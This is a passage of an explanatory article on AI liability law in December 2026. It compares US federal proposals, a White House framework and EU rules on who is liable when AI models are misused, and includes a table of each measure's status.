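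The wording is also unclear about ordinary lawsuits. The framework says states should keep enforcing general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and product liability claims rely on general law. But Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that it is unclear whether the White House wants to override such claims. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible shield to the statutory protection for gun manufacturers. If Congress read the framework that broadly, developers would lose much of their financial reason to prevent crimes that their models make easier. Unlike Ball's proposal, the shield would require nothing of them in exchange.

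Of all these rules, the EU's directive comes closest to matching liability with control in this example. The app company is clearly liable for the product it chose and sold, while the developer would be liable for defects that existed when it released the model. The directive's weakness is that the flatmate may receive no compensation if the app company is bankrupt and the open-source exemption protects the developer.

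### What is law in December 2026

The European rules are law, although some have not yet taken effect. None of the US federal proposals has been enacted, but ordinary injury law already applies to AI developers, as Lawfare explains, and the lawsuits against OpenAI and xAI rely on it.

| Measure | What it would do about misuse | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Makes some modifiers responsible as providers of high-risk systems | Law; starts to apply in December 2027 |
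| Product Liability Directive | Makes commercial modifiers liable as manufacturers | Law; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Makes developers strictly liable, with an exception for substantial modification | Senate bill; not law |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Makes developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Senate bill; not law |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | House draft |
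| Senate negotiators' plan | Creates a duty of care over catastrophic risks and overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation; no text published by mid-September |
| White House framework | Stops states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful acts | Non-binding recommendation |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable | Model text for states |
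| Ball's safe harbour | Protects certified developers from claims over misuse | Proposal in a paper |

The American proposals have conflicting aims. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would add criminal as well as civil liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Less than a week later, Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act, which covers harm caused by developers' agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In June, however, she had joined the Republican Jay Obernolte in proposing to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Republicans also disagree among themselves. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, published two days before the White House framework, differed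 from it on developers' liability, according to the National Law Review.

The Senate negotiators' plan would apply only to the most capable models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A chatbot that helps someone drug a flatmate is dangerous but does not pose a catastrophic risk, so a law like this could leave most everyday misuse to the courts.

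Any bill Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who take control of both chambers that month, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).
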